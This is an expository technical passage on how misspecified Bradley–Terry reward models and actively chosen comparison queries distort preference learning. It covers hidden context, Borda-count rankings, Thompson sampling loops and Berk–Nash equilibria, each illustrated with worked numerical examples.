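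Under that second assumption, the share of the whole population that prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The cycles arise because only a limited number of raters vote. For a fixed set of answers with unequal weights, they would disappear as more people voted. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about how often a large population's preferences are cyclic, which has to be measured.

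### Hidden context and the Borda count

Pooling comparisons can distort a reward model even when there are no preference cycles. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income, mood, or criterion for judging. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others.

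In one of their examples, every rater reliably picks the answer that is worth more to them.

| Answer | Worth to raters | Average utility | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of raters, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% | 1.03 |
| B | 3 to 90% of raters, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 25% | 0 |

The raters who value B at only 1 are among those who get nothing from A. So 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A also has more than twice the average utility of B. But fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to equal numbers of each comparison gives the scores in the last column, which rank B first.

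The model has one adjustable number per answer, so in general it cannot match every pairwise percentage. At the minimum of the training penalty, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. Here the model predicts that A beats B 46% of the time and C 74% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but their average, 60%, matches A's observed average. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the answer with the best average record gets the highest score. Here that answer is B, because it beats C so often.

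In the theorem, the score can take any value for any answer, so the result already covers an infinitely flexible network. The theorem also assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared. If the learner in this example never asked about C, the fitted model would put A first, because 60% of raters prefer A to B. The ranking from pooled raters therefore depends on the query rule as well as on the raters.

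Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. If a third of A's supporters, who are 20% of all raters, claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 55% and A would move into first place.

Comparisons lose information about how much people care, and collecting more comparisons does not recover it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with two populations choosing between an answer worth 0 to everyone and an alternative. In the first population, half the people value the alternative at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50 to 50, so no method can distinguish them from their votes.

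Average utility is a common target. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026), for example, defines the true objective as the average of all users' rewards. It may not be the right target, since it gives most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted score does rank answers by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent variation to every answer's utility. The fitted ranking differs from the average-utility ranking when some answers divide people much more than others do, as A does here.

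### How common each misfit is

Many recent measurements of cycles come from language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A judge that chose at random for each pair among three answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so some of these cycles may be noise on answers of similar quality.

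*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether noise alone explains the inconsistency in language models' choices. If the models had one underlying ranking with ordinary noise, and A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A would beat C at least as often as A beat B and at least as often as B beat C. For every combination of model and dataset, the choices broke this rule by more than noise could explain. This matters for anyone who uses language models as raters, but it does not show that people behave the same way.

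One indirect test on preference data is whether a model that can represent cycles predicts better. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) add a cyclic term to the usual difference in scores and compare this hybrid with a plain Bradley–Terry model and with a general preference model, which represents cycles but has no separate score. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the hybrid got 70.95%, Bradley–Terry 70.10% and the general model 70.08%. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the hybrid led Bradley–Terry by 1.7 points.

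These gains are small, and some changes to the hybrid's design shifted its results by about as much. Moving from the small Gemma to the larger Llama raised the Bradley–Terry model's result by 14 points. The two models differ in more than size, but the contrast suggests that features and capacity matter far more than cycles on this test. However, the test puts little weight on cycles, because the task is to pick the best of four answers, which a model can do by giving each answer a single score. The hybrid did learn cycles almost perfectly in another experiment, but Huang and colleagues had built the cycles into that experiment's data.

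The evidence that pooling matters is stronger. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained only on harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of pairs, and the model trained on both kinds of judgement did so in 25%. The researchers also trained models that output a range of utilities for each answer. By these models' estimates, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data, 77% in the harmlessness data and only 53% in the combined data.

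Siththaranjan and colleagues exaggerated the problem on purpose. In the original data, the models could tell from the prompt which standard applied, which shows that a flexible network can sometimes infer the hidden context. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the other standard. The results show what severe pooling does but don't measure how common it is. Pairwise choices alone may not be enough to separate the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that such choices cannot identify the mix of rater types, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

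The best recent evidence on preferences that form or change during questioning comes from repeated ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings that one person gave to very similar material on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests, the figure was 36%, but it covers only seven pairs of prompts, four of which differed in how harmful they really were. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

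Comparisons are probably more stable than these figures suggest. A rater whose ratings all drift up by 20 points still picks the same answer from a pair, and Dwaracherla and colleagues noted that a single person seldom contradicts a recent choice. But the inconsistency in PluriHarms was partly systematic. The less consistent raters judged the prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly arithmetic, because a rater who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

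Measuring systematic mistakes requires an independent way to check people's answers, which comparisons alone do not provide. The closest evidence comes from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), which studies people who teach robots by demonstration and attend to some features while neglecting others. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a bystander. A posterior built from such demonstrations is misleading about the neglected features, and a learner that starts from it has to use its early queries to correct the error.

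### How sensitive the inferred reward is to a wrong model of people

A common misfit might still do little damage. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how wrong an inferred reward can be when the learner's model of human behaviour is slightly inaccurate. They also study demonstrations, and they measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's actual behaviour.

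Their first, discouraging result is that when actions come from a continuous range, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the learner to a reward very far from the true one. In their example, the person departs from the model only when the true reward parameter is close to zero, and is then a billion times more likely than predicted to choose actions within one tiny interval. An action from that interval should lead the learner to infer that the parameter is near zero, but its model of the person doesn't include this departure. If the interval is narrow enough, the departure adds almost nothing to the divergence.

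Real people are unlikely to have quirks placed exactly where the learner happens to look. Hong and colleagues therefore add an assumption that rules them out: the log-probability of each action must be a smoothly curved, single-peaked function of the reward parameters. They then prove that

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where c measures how sharply the function curves. Halving the error in the model of people halves the bound. In a test with ten people playing a game called Lunar Lander, the inferred reward did improve steadily as the learner's model approached the way they really played.

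The bound applies only when the true reward is in the class and the learner is wrong only about how people act on it. It can therefore help with a wrong link, but it does not cover missing features or pooled raters. The curvature c can also be small. For a Bradley–Terry model with one parameter and two answers one unit apart, c would be p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so a similar bound for comparisons would be about 25 times looser at 99% than at 50%.

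*Human irrationality* (2021) shows that the usual assumption about people, that they choose noisily but rationally, can be wrong enough to matter. It compares learners that make this assumption with learners that know a simulated person's bias. The wrong assumption did much more harm than the differences between biases. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to see, and a learner that assumes rational choice concludes that the small reward is worth almost as much. This doesn't contradict the result of Hong and colleagues, because ignoring short-sightedness is a large error in the model of the person.

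A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had, which is the problem studied in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). If someone picks A over B without knowing that C exists, a learner that assumes C was available will wrongly infer that the person prefers A to C. This error is less likely with comparisons because both answers are on the screen, but it could still occur if the rater reads only the opening of each answer and the reward model scores the full text.

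### The case that the misfit is small

Many developers regard the Bradley–Terry model as good enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a method for preparing preference data at scale, accepts that human preferences are often cyclic but uses the model as a "smooth surrogate" for them. The method looks for clusters of conflicting judgements, then corrects or gives less weight to those that contradict a trusted reward model. The small gains that Huang and colleagues found support the view that the model is good enough, as does the success of uncertainty-guided queries with simulated raters whose scores the learner probably could not reproduce. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

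Cleaning conflicts out of the data is sensible if they are mistakes. But if they reflect real differences between people, cleaning hides the misfit, because a Bradley–Terry model will then fit the cleaned data well whatever people really prefer. On present evidence, cycles in preferences probably matter little on everyday requests where quality is clear. Pooling raters who have different preferences is a more serious concern, especially for judgements about harm and other contested values, and a larger network does not solve it unless the prompt reveals which kind of rater is answering.

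To find the cause, researchers would need several hundred people to compare all three pairs within the same sets of three answers. They would also need to record who made each choice and repeat some questions. They could then train Bradley–Terry models of increasing size and measure how closely each predicts the observed percentages. If the error shrank as the models grew, that would point to missing features or capacity. If it shrank only when the models were also given the identity of the person choosing, pooling different people's choices would be the cause.

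The number of votes required is large but manageable. In the earlier example where half the raters click at random, the Bradley–Terry model predicts 83% for a comparison whose true figure is 74%. Separating the two by three standard errors takes about 400 votes on each pair, or 1,200 for one set of answers. Researchers would also need to check for mistakes by raters, using questions whose right answers can be established independently, for example by running code. Existing data are a poor substitute because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the most widely used datasets rarely contain repeat judgments of the same output by the same person.

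## Tracing how the wrong questions get asked

Comparing all three pairs in a set of three answers would expose many misfits, but a learner that chooses its own questions may never collect those comparisons. The three-answer example shows why. People value the short, medium and long answers at 0, 1 and 0, and the model scores each answer as θ times its length.

### Short against long, again and again

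Suppose the learner starts with a standard normal prior for θ. Each value of θ that double Thompson sampling draws ranks either the long or the short answer first, depending on the sign of θ. The rule redraws until it has two different answers, so the person sees the short and the long answer.

People split evenly on this pair. If the first person picks the long answer, the probability that θ is positive rises from 50% to about 78%. If the next person picks the short one, the probability returns to 50%. Over many answers, the estimate of θ settles near 0, the only value at which the model predicts an even split. After n answers, the posterior's standard deviation is about 1/√n, which is 0.1 after 100 answers and 0.01 after 10,000.

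But more comparisons do not settle whether θ is positive or negative. The posterior's width shrinks as about 1/√n, and its centre typically lies about that far from 0. If every comparison is between a short answer and a long one, then after many comparisons the posterior probability that θ is positive is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Double Thompson sampling therefore keeps collecting comparisons between two equally poor answers.

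### How the medium answer gets in

The medium answer can appear only through the random fallback, which applies when the first draw and all 30 later draws have the same sign. If p is the posterior probability that θ is positive, the chance of this is p³¹ + (1 − p)³¹. That is about one in a billion when p is 50%, 4% when p is 90%, and 73% when p is 99%. Averaged over all values of p, it is one in 16. The fallback picks the medium answer half the time, so about 3% of questions would include it. (An ensemble of ten networks would fall back more often. Even with p at 50%, all ten have the same sign about once in 500 times.)

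Suppose that after 10,000 comparisons of short with long, 5,100 people happen to have chosen the long answer. Then θ is about 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the learner puts the probability that θ is positive at 98%. The rule now uses its fallback for about half its questions, so a quarter of all questions compare long with medium. People choose the medium answer 73% of the time. The model cannot represent a preference for medium length, so it treats each vote for medium over long only as a vote for the shorter answer, and θ falls. If the votes between short and long split evenly in the meantime, θ returns to 0 after about 870 comparisons of long with medium, of which the medium answer wins about 630.

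If θ had drifted below 0, the fallback would have compared short with medium. The medium answer would have won again, but as the longer of the two, so θ would have risen. The fallback questions therefore push θ towards 0 from either side, which also makes further fallbacks rarer, but they never make the medium answer the recommendation. Dai and colleagues call this kind of feedback loop self-defeating, because acting on a belief produces evidence against it.

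### Infomax picks the same pair

Infomax arrives at the same comparison by a different calculation. If two answers differ in length by d, the model predicts that people choose the longer one with probability σ(dθ). Near θ = 0 this is roughly 1/2 + dθ/4, so its variance across the posterior is

variance of the prediction ≈ d² × variance of θ / 16.

The short and long answers differ by 2 and the neighbouring pairs by 1, so the prediction for short against long has four times the variance. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for θ, the variances are about 0.0025 and 0.0006. Expected information gain is also four times as large for short against long, because all the average predictions are near 50%.

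Once the posterior is narrow, short against long has the highest variance for any θ between about −1.06 and 1.06, not just for θ very close to 0. The best fit to any mix of the three comparisons lies between −1 and 1. An early run of identical votes could briefly lead infomax to choose a neighbouring pair. After that, it would show only the short and long answers, since it has no random fallback.

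If length were all that people cared about, this would be a good way to choose questions, because the pair with the largest difference in length is the most sensitive test of how much length matters. But it is also the only pair that leaves out the answer people like best.

### A perfect fit to the answers collected

With θ at 0, the model's predictions compare with people's choices as follows.

| Comparison | Model predicts | People choose | How often double Thompson sampling asks |
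|---|---|---|---|
| Long over short | 50% | 50% | Nearly always |
| Medium over short | 50% | 73% | Rarely |
| Long over medium | 50% | 27% | Rarely |

The fit on the first row is perfect, so no other model could predict these choices better. Testing on held-out answers would not help, because they would come from the same comparison. A developer looking at the results could reasonably conclude that people don't care about length.

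Even asking about the neighbouring pairs would not automatically reveal the misfit. If the learner asked about both pairs equally often, the longer answer would win 73% of the time in one and 27% in the other, or 50% overall. Predictions and results would again both be 50% in a check that pooled the two pairs, so the developer would have to look at each pair separately to see the misfit.

### Different questions, different best fit

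With other mixes of questions, θ settles elsewhere. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, write the average divergence for a set of comparisons as

average divergence = Σ (share of questions about pair i, j) × D(i, j),

where D(i, j) is the divergence for one pair. The best-fitting parameter minimises this sum, so the shares act as weights.

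If the learner asks only about the neighbouring pairs, the sum is smallest when the predicted chance that the longer answer wins equals its actual win rate. Suppose 90% of the questions compare medium with short and 10% compare long with medium. The longer answer then wins 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 27% of the time, or about 68%. The value of θ that predicts 68% is 0.78.

| Medium against short | Long against medium | Short against long | Best-fitting θ | Ranked first |
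|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | +0.78 | Long |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | −0.78 | Short |
| 45% | 5% | 50% | +0.15 | Long |
| One third | One third | One third | 0 | Tie |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | Tie |

People's preferences are the same in every row. The sign of θ depends only on which neighbouring pair the learner queries more often. Comparisons of short with long move θ towards 0 but cannot change its sign.

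The outcome in the first row is worse than a tie. Most of the evidence shows that people prefer the medium answer to the short one, and the model generalises from this to recommend the long answer. It predicts that 68% of people prefer long to medium, but only 27% do. After 10,000 answers the standard deviation of θ is about 0.02, so the learner assigns practically no probability to longer answers being worse.

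Random querying can produce a similar skew. Suppose a language model writes short answers 45% of the time, medium ones 50% and long ones 5%. If the developers draw pairs at random and discard those with two identical answers, they compare medium with short nine times as often as long with medium. The best-fitting θ is 0.57, and the reward model scores long answers highest, even though few of the comparisons included them.

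A more flexible reward model would remove the problem in this example, but not in general. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove that even if a reward model can give any score to any answer, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each answer appears in the comparisons when people's preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. The proof uses the same matching of average win rates that leads to the Borda count. If the model is wrong about how often A beats B, showing B more often gives that error more weight in A's average. The old scores no longer match the average, so the best fit changes. The result applies to cyclic preferences and many cases of pooled raters.

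The choice of questions can reverse a ranking that the model can get right. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Three answers have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the language model has a single adjustable parameter. For small changes to the language model, its implied rewards are −α for the best answer, α for the second-best and 0 for the worst, so any negative α ranks the best answer first.

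If nearly all the comparisons are between the second-best answer and the worst, α comes out near 1, because that value reproduces the 73% preference for the second-best, and the best answer then ranks last. Training makes the language model less likely to write the best answer, and the average true reward falls below that of the untrained model. If nearly all the comparisons are instead between the best answer and the second-best, α comes out near −0.5 and the best answer ranks first. The failure in the first case occurs even with unlimited comparisons, with choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A shortage of good answers to show doesn't cause it either, since the untrained model writes all three answers equally often.

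Equal numbers of each comparison would also have put the best answer first. By the same formula, the second-best answer overtakes it only if the number of comparisons between second-best and worst exceeds twice the number between best and second-best plus about 1.65 times the number between best and worst. This requires a fairly extreme mix, whereas in the three-answer example any imbalance between the neighbouring pairs determines which answer is recommended.

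### Three separate mechanisms

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that active learning relies on its model twice, once to interpret the data and once to choose them. In preference collection, this allows a misfit to do harm through three mechanisms:

- The learner's uncertainty is blind to whatever the model class omits.
- The choice of questions moves the best-fitting parameter.
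- The answers collected can hide the misfit.

The examples show that these problems can occur separately. Asking only about short and long answers hides the misfit but leaves the best fit the same as with equal numbers of all three comparisons. The 90 to 10 mix moves the best fit but doesn't completely hide the misfit, because the model is badly wrong on the 10% of questions that compare long with medium. With equal numbers of each comparison, the misfit is visible and θ favours neither extreme, but the posterior still contains no model that ranks the medium answer first.

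The usual uncertainty estimates generally have that blindness. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that posteriors and ensembles measure how much the fitted models vary but leave out the error those models share. In one demonstration, they trained an ensemble of networks on a curve that was hard to learn in one region, where the data had almost no noise. The networks made the same systematic error there, so their predictions differed little, and the ensemble counted the error as noise in the data.

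Likewise, after 10,000 comparisons of short with long, the three-answer learner predicts a 50% chance that medium is chosen over short, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point. It treats the choice as a coin toss that more questions cannot make easier to predict, although 73% of people choose the medium answer. Query rules that avoid noisy comparisons and look for disagreement therefore give this comparison low priority.

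Larger networks reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Jiménez and colleagues accept that a sufficiently flexible network can represent almost any function, but they show that limited data and the penalties used in training can also produce shared errors. The usual estimates leave these out too.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) partly defends such estimates. It includes a theorem that a model whose uncertainty is calibrated in a strict sense cannot express its own bias through the spread of its predictions, but it argues that calibrated models can still be trusted locally. This calibration requires, among other things, that average predictions match what happens. The three-answer learner would meet that requirement when comparing the short answer with the long one but fail it when comparing the medium answer with the short one, so the defence is only useful if someone checks the comparisons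 that the learner doesn't choose.

### When the misfit does little or no harm

If the model class is correct, none of the three mechanisms makes the learner converge to a wrong limit, as long as it keeps asking enough different questions. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove this for a Bradley–Terry model that gives each item its own score. They show that the posterior converges to the true scores if every pair receives at least some fixed share of the questions in the long run, even when the learner chooses each pair based on all earlier answers.

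The true scores make the divergence zero on every pair, so the weighted sum is zero whatever the weights. Any other set of scores gets at least one pair wrong, and that pair always has some weight, so the sum stays above zero. The weights therefore affect how quickly the learner rules out wrong scores, but not which scores are best. A learner can guarantee each pair its required share of questions by asking about a random pair a small fraction of the time.

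The same change would fix the problem in the three-answer example. If each answer had its own score, comparing short with long would leave the medium answer's score uncertain. Some draws from the posterior would rank it first, so double Thompson sampling would show it to people, and their choices would reveal that they like it.

Sloman and colleagues simulated people deciding whether to accept gambles. When the simulated people followed the theory of choice that the learner assumed, so that its model class was correct, the learner reached practically the same accuracy with selected questions as with random ones, but sooner.

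A wrong class can also be harmless. Suppose people like longer answers, but with diminishing returns, so the short, medium and long answers are worth 0, 1 and 1.5. The model still scores each answer as θ times its length. No θ fits every comparison, because the step from short to medium is worth twice as much as the step from medium to long. Comparing only medium with short gives a best-fitting θ of 1, comparing only long with medium gives 0.5, and every mix of the three comparisons gives a value in between. Since θ is always positive, the model ranks the long answer first, as people do.

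All three mechanisms are still present in this case. The class omits the diminishing returns, so disagreement within it cannot reveal them. The questions still change θ. If the learner asks only about short and long, θ is 0.75 and the model correctly predicts that 82% of people prefer the long answer. It predicts 68% for both neighbouring pairs, when the true figures are 73% for medium over short and 62% for long over medium. The misfit is hidden just as well as before, but the recommendation is correct.

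Wrong assumptions about noise are often harmless in a similar way. Jayasinghe and colleagues simulated active learning with some outcomes replaced by coin tosses, which makes the Bradley–Terry formula wrong but leaves the better item more likely to win in every pair. At a moderate level of noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes had little effect on the ranking. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to simulated comparisons whose noise followed a different distribution. The estimated effects of the items' measured attributes remained unbiased, although one item's score was off by more than 0.16.

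Selective questions can even help when the model is wrong. Tang and colleagues show that some selections push the estimate in the opposite direction to the model's error, partly cancelling it. In the earlier example of pooled raters, leaving answer C out of the comparisons helped in this way, putting the answer with the highest average utility first. But it is hard to tell which selections will help without knowing how the model is wrong.

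Whether a misfit is harmless also depends on which answers are available. In the diminishing-returns case, suppose the language model begins to write answers of length 10 that people find tedious and value at −1. The reward model scores them at 10θ, well above the long answer's 3θ, so they become the new recommendation. Training a language model to maximise the reward would encourage such answers, so a misfit that was harmless during collection could become harmful afterwards.

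## Working out where Thompson sampling ends up

A misspecified learner's best-fitting parameter depends on the questions it asks, and an active learner chooses its questions based on its current beliefs. Predicting the long-run result therefore requires tracking both how beliefs shape the questions and how the answers change the beliefs. Dai and colleagues do this for the smallest interesting case, a learner with two actions and two candidate models, both false. Their learner uses ordinary Thompson sampling in a bandit with numerical rewards.

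### Log-odds and drift

Let π be the posterior probability of model 1. Its log-odds are S = ln(π/(1 − π)), which is 0 when the two models are equally likely and about 4.6 when π is 99%. As with votes, each reward changes S by its log-probability under model 1 minus its log-probability under model 2.

The average size of this addition depends on which action produced the reward. Dai and colleagues call it the drift, and write Δ₁ for action 1 and Δ₂ for action 2. It equals model 2's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth minus model 1's, so a positive drift means that rewards from that action favour model 1 on average. If rewards have normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, the formula is

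Δ = ½ × (model 2's squared error − model 1's squared error),

where a model's error is the gap between the mean reward it predicts for the action and the true mean.

Suppose model 1 ranks action 1 first and model 2 ranks action 2 first. Thompson sampling then takes action 1 with probability π, so the average change in S per round is πΔ₁ + (1 − π)Δ₂. The signs of Δ₁ and Δ₂ determine what happens in the long run.

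### The possible endings

If both models rank the same action first, the learner takes that action in every round. The rewards then come from a fixed distribution, and the posterior concentrates on whichever model predicts them better, as in Berk's theorem, but the learner's behaviour doesn't change. If the other action is actually better, the learner loses the difference in expected reward in every round, however much data it collects.

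When the models disagree about the best action, there are three cases.

| Case | Rewards from action 1 favour | Rewards from action 2 favour | Long-run beliefs | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model dominates | Model 1 | Model 1 | Certain of model 1 | Zero if action 1 is better, otherwise the full gap |
| Self-confirming | Model 1 | Model 2 | Certain of one model, partly by luck | Zero or the full gap |
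| Self-defeating | Model 2 | Model 1 | Never settle | The gap times the share of rounds spent on the worse action |

Model 2 can also dominate. The classification requires exactly one action to be optimal under each model, and the additions to S to have finite variance. We assume normal noise only to simplify the arithmetic.

A model that fits better under both actions dominates, meaning that it wins out from any starting belief, but it can still rank the actions wrongly. Suppose the true mean rewards are 0.6 for action 1 and 0.7 for action 2. Model 1 predicts 0.7 and 0.6, and model 2 predicts 0.2 and 1.2. Model 1 is much closer on both actions, so it dominates, and the learner settles on action 1, which has the lower true mean reward. Model 2 ranks the actions correctly despite its larger errors.

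### Beliefs that cycle

Now suppose model 1 predicts mean rewards of 1 and 0 for actions 1 and 2, model 2 predicts 0 and 1, and the true means are 0.2 and 0.1. For action 1, model 1 is wrong by 0.8 and model 2 by 0.2, so Δ₁ = ½ × (0.04 − 0.64) = −0.30. For action 2, model 1 is wrong by 0.1 and model 2 by 0.9, so Δ₂ = ½ × (0.81 − 0.01) = +0.40. Each model greatly overestimates the reward of the action it ranks higher, so whenever the learner acts on one model, the results favour the other.

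This is the self-defeating case. When the learner is nearly sure of model 1, S falls by about 0.30 per round, and when it is nearly sure of model 2, S rises by about 0.40. Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior then fluctuates forever, with a stable long-run distribution of beliefs. The average change in S over the long run must be zero, so if α is the share of rounds in which the learner takes action 1, then −0.30α + 0.40(1 − α) = 0, and α is about 57%. The learner takes the worse action in the other 43% of rounds and loses 0.043 per round on average, compared with 0.05 if it chose by tossing a coin.

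The beliefs swing widely instead of staying near 57%, because the noise in a single reward moves S by about 1, much more than the drift does. If we approximate S by a continuous process, the posterior probability of one model or the other is above 90% nearly a third of the time. A developer who looked at the posterior then could easily think learning had finished.

Dai and colleagues apply the theory to a firm that sets prices while learning about demand. They show that the firm can cycle between prices if it underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price. Suppose it sells 7.5 − 2p units on average at a price of p, but its two models of demand are 6 − p and 4 − p, for which the best prices are 3 and 2. At a price of 3 it sells 1.5 units, which is closer to the low-demand model's prediction of 1 than to the high-demand model's 3, so the evidence favours a price of 2. At a price of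 2 it sells 3.5 units, which is closer to the high-demand model's 4 than to the low-demand model's 2, so the evidence favours a price of 3. The firm spends half its time at each price, although average revenue is 7 at a price of 2 and only 4.5 at a price of 3. If it overestimates price sensitivity instead, it settles permanently on one of the two prices.

### Beliefs that lock in

The two models still predict (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the true means are now 0.8 and 0.9. For action 1, model 1 is wrong by 0.2 and model 2 by 0.8, which gives Δ₁ = +0.30. For action 2, the errors are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives Δ₂ = −0.40. Each action now produces evidence for the model that predicts the higher mean for it. The learner eventually becomes certain of one model and takes the same action forever. If that is action 1, it loses an average of 0.1 per round compared with action 2.

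Early luck and the starting belief determine which model the learner ends up with. With even starting odds, the continuous approximation gives about a 41% chance of locking in on action 1, the worse one. The average drift is zero when the belief in model 1 is −Δ₂/(Δ₁ − Δ₂), which is 57% here. A learner that starts at 50% is below this tipping point, so it is more likely to end up with model 2. An appendix to the paper mistakenly gives the same formula as the chance of locking in on action 1. The theorem in the main text correctly makes that chance depend on the starting belief.

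Dai and colleagues point out that the signs of the drifts depend on the truth and the models, not on the decision rule. The same cases therefore arise with other rules based on the posterior, including one that draws several models and takes a majority vote. The choice of rule affects how often the learner takes each action at a given belief, and therefore the odds of each ending.

Occasional random actions may not break the lock-in. Suppose the learner is nearly certain of model 1 but acts at random in 10% of rounds, so it takes action 1 in 95% of rounds and action 2 in 5%. S still rises by 0.95 × 0.30 − 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.265 per round. A small share of random actions is enough when the model class is correct, but here both models are false, and the learner settles on the one that fits the data better overall. A person looking at the raw data could still learn from the random rounds, since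 the average reward from action 2 would be visibly higher.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Economists have a general concept for where such a loop can settle. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) combines Berk's theorem on wrong models with Nash's idea that, in equilibrium, nobody wants to change what they are doing. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the actions are the best ones given the beliefs, and the beliefs put all their probability on the models that best fit the data those actions produce.

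The pricing firm is an example if it can believe in any demand curve of the form a − p, instead of only two. At a price of p, the best-fitting a is 7.5 − p, and for a given a, the best price appears to be a/2. Both conditions hold only when a = 5 and p = 2.5. The firm then expects to sell 2.5 units and does sell 2.5 on average, so its sales give no sign of a mistake. The true best price is 1.875, which would raise average revenue from 6.25 to about 7.03.

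Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They assume finite sets of actions and outcomes, Bayesian updating, and models that do not rule out events that really happen. The theorem does not guarantee that behaviour settles, and there can be several equilibria. In the lock-in example, both endings are equilibria, and Thompson sampling reaches one or the other, each with a definite probability.

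The cycling example with true means of 0.2 and 0.1 also has an equilibrium, but the learner never settles there. In that equilibrium, the learner takes action 1 in 4/7 of rounds and gives each model a probability of 1/2. That mix of actions makes both models fit equally well, and that belief makes both actions look equally good. But at that belief, Thompson sampling takes action 1 with probability 1/2, not 4/7, and the next reward moves the belief away anyway. Over many rounds, the learner takes action 1 about as often as in the equilibrium, but its beliefs keep swinging between the models, so a prediction about them has to be a distribution rather than a single value.

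Cycling also depends on the learner having only a few candidate models. According to Dai and colleagues, a pricing error makes a learner with two models cycle, but the same error leads to a stable equilibrium when the firm considers a continuous range of demand levels and always sets the price that looks best. Reward models usually have continuous parameters, as in the three-answer example, where θ settled near 0. The equilibrium can still be a bad one.

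### More than two models

For a longer list of candidate models, Dai and colleagues track each model's log-odds against a reference model. The average movement is again a weighted average of fixed drifts, one for the action that is best under each model, but each drift is now a list of numbers. If no set of weights makes the average zero, the learner eventually rules out at least one model, and the same analysis then applies to those that remain. If some set of weights does, beliefs keep fluctuating among all the models when that balance is stable, and some models drop out when it is unstable. The paper gives sufficient conditions for each outcome but no test that covers every case.

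Fluctuation among all the candidate models becomes unlikely as their number grows. If the entries in the drifts are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that a balance exists among m models is 1/2^(m−1), or one in two for two models and one in 512 for ten. Sampling could still cycle among a few models after the rest drop out. The calculation is only a rough guide to an ensemble of reward models, because its members train on the same answers and are far from independent.

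Dai (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, shows that if a group of models contains, for every model outside it, a member that fits better by a definite margin whatever the action, then the expected probability of the models outside the group falls exponentially fast. Behavior within the group is harder to predict. In simulations where the learner fitted a quadratic curve to rewards that were not quadratic, the most probable parameters did not converge to a single point, and different runs approached different values. The paper also proves that the average regret per round stays below a constant, but this guarantee is weak because it holds for any learner whose possible loss per round is limited.

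### Two draws and a comparison

These theorems cover a single draw followed by a numerical reward, whereas double Thompson sampling shows two answers and observes a choice. The drift calculation still works in simple cases. Suppose one of two reward models ranks answer A first and the other ranks answer B first. The rule redraws until it has two different answers, so it nearly always compares A with B, whatever the learner believes. S therefore drifts at a constant rate towards the model that predicts this comparison better.

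Infomax has the same property when there are only two models. The variance for any pair is π(1 − π) times the squared difference between the two predictions, so the ranking of the pairs never changes. With more models the ranking can change, so beliefs again affect which questions are asked.

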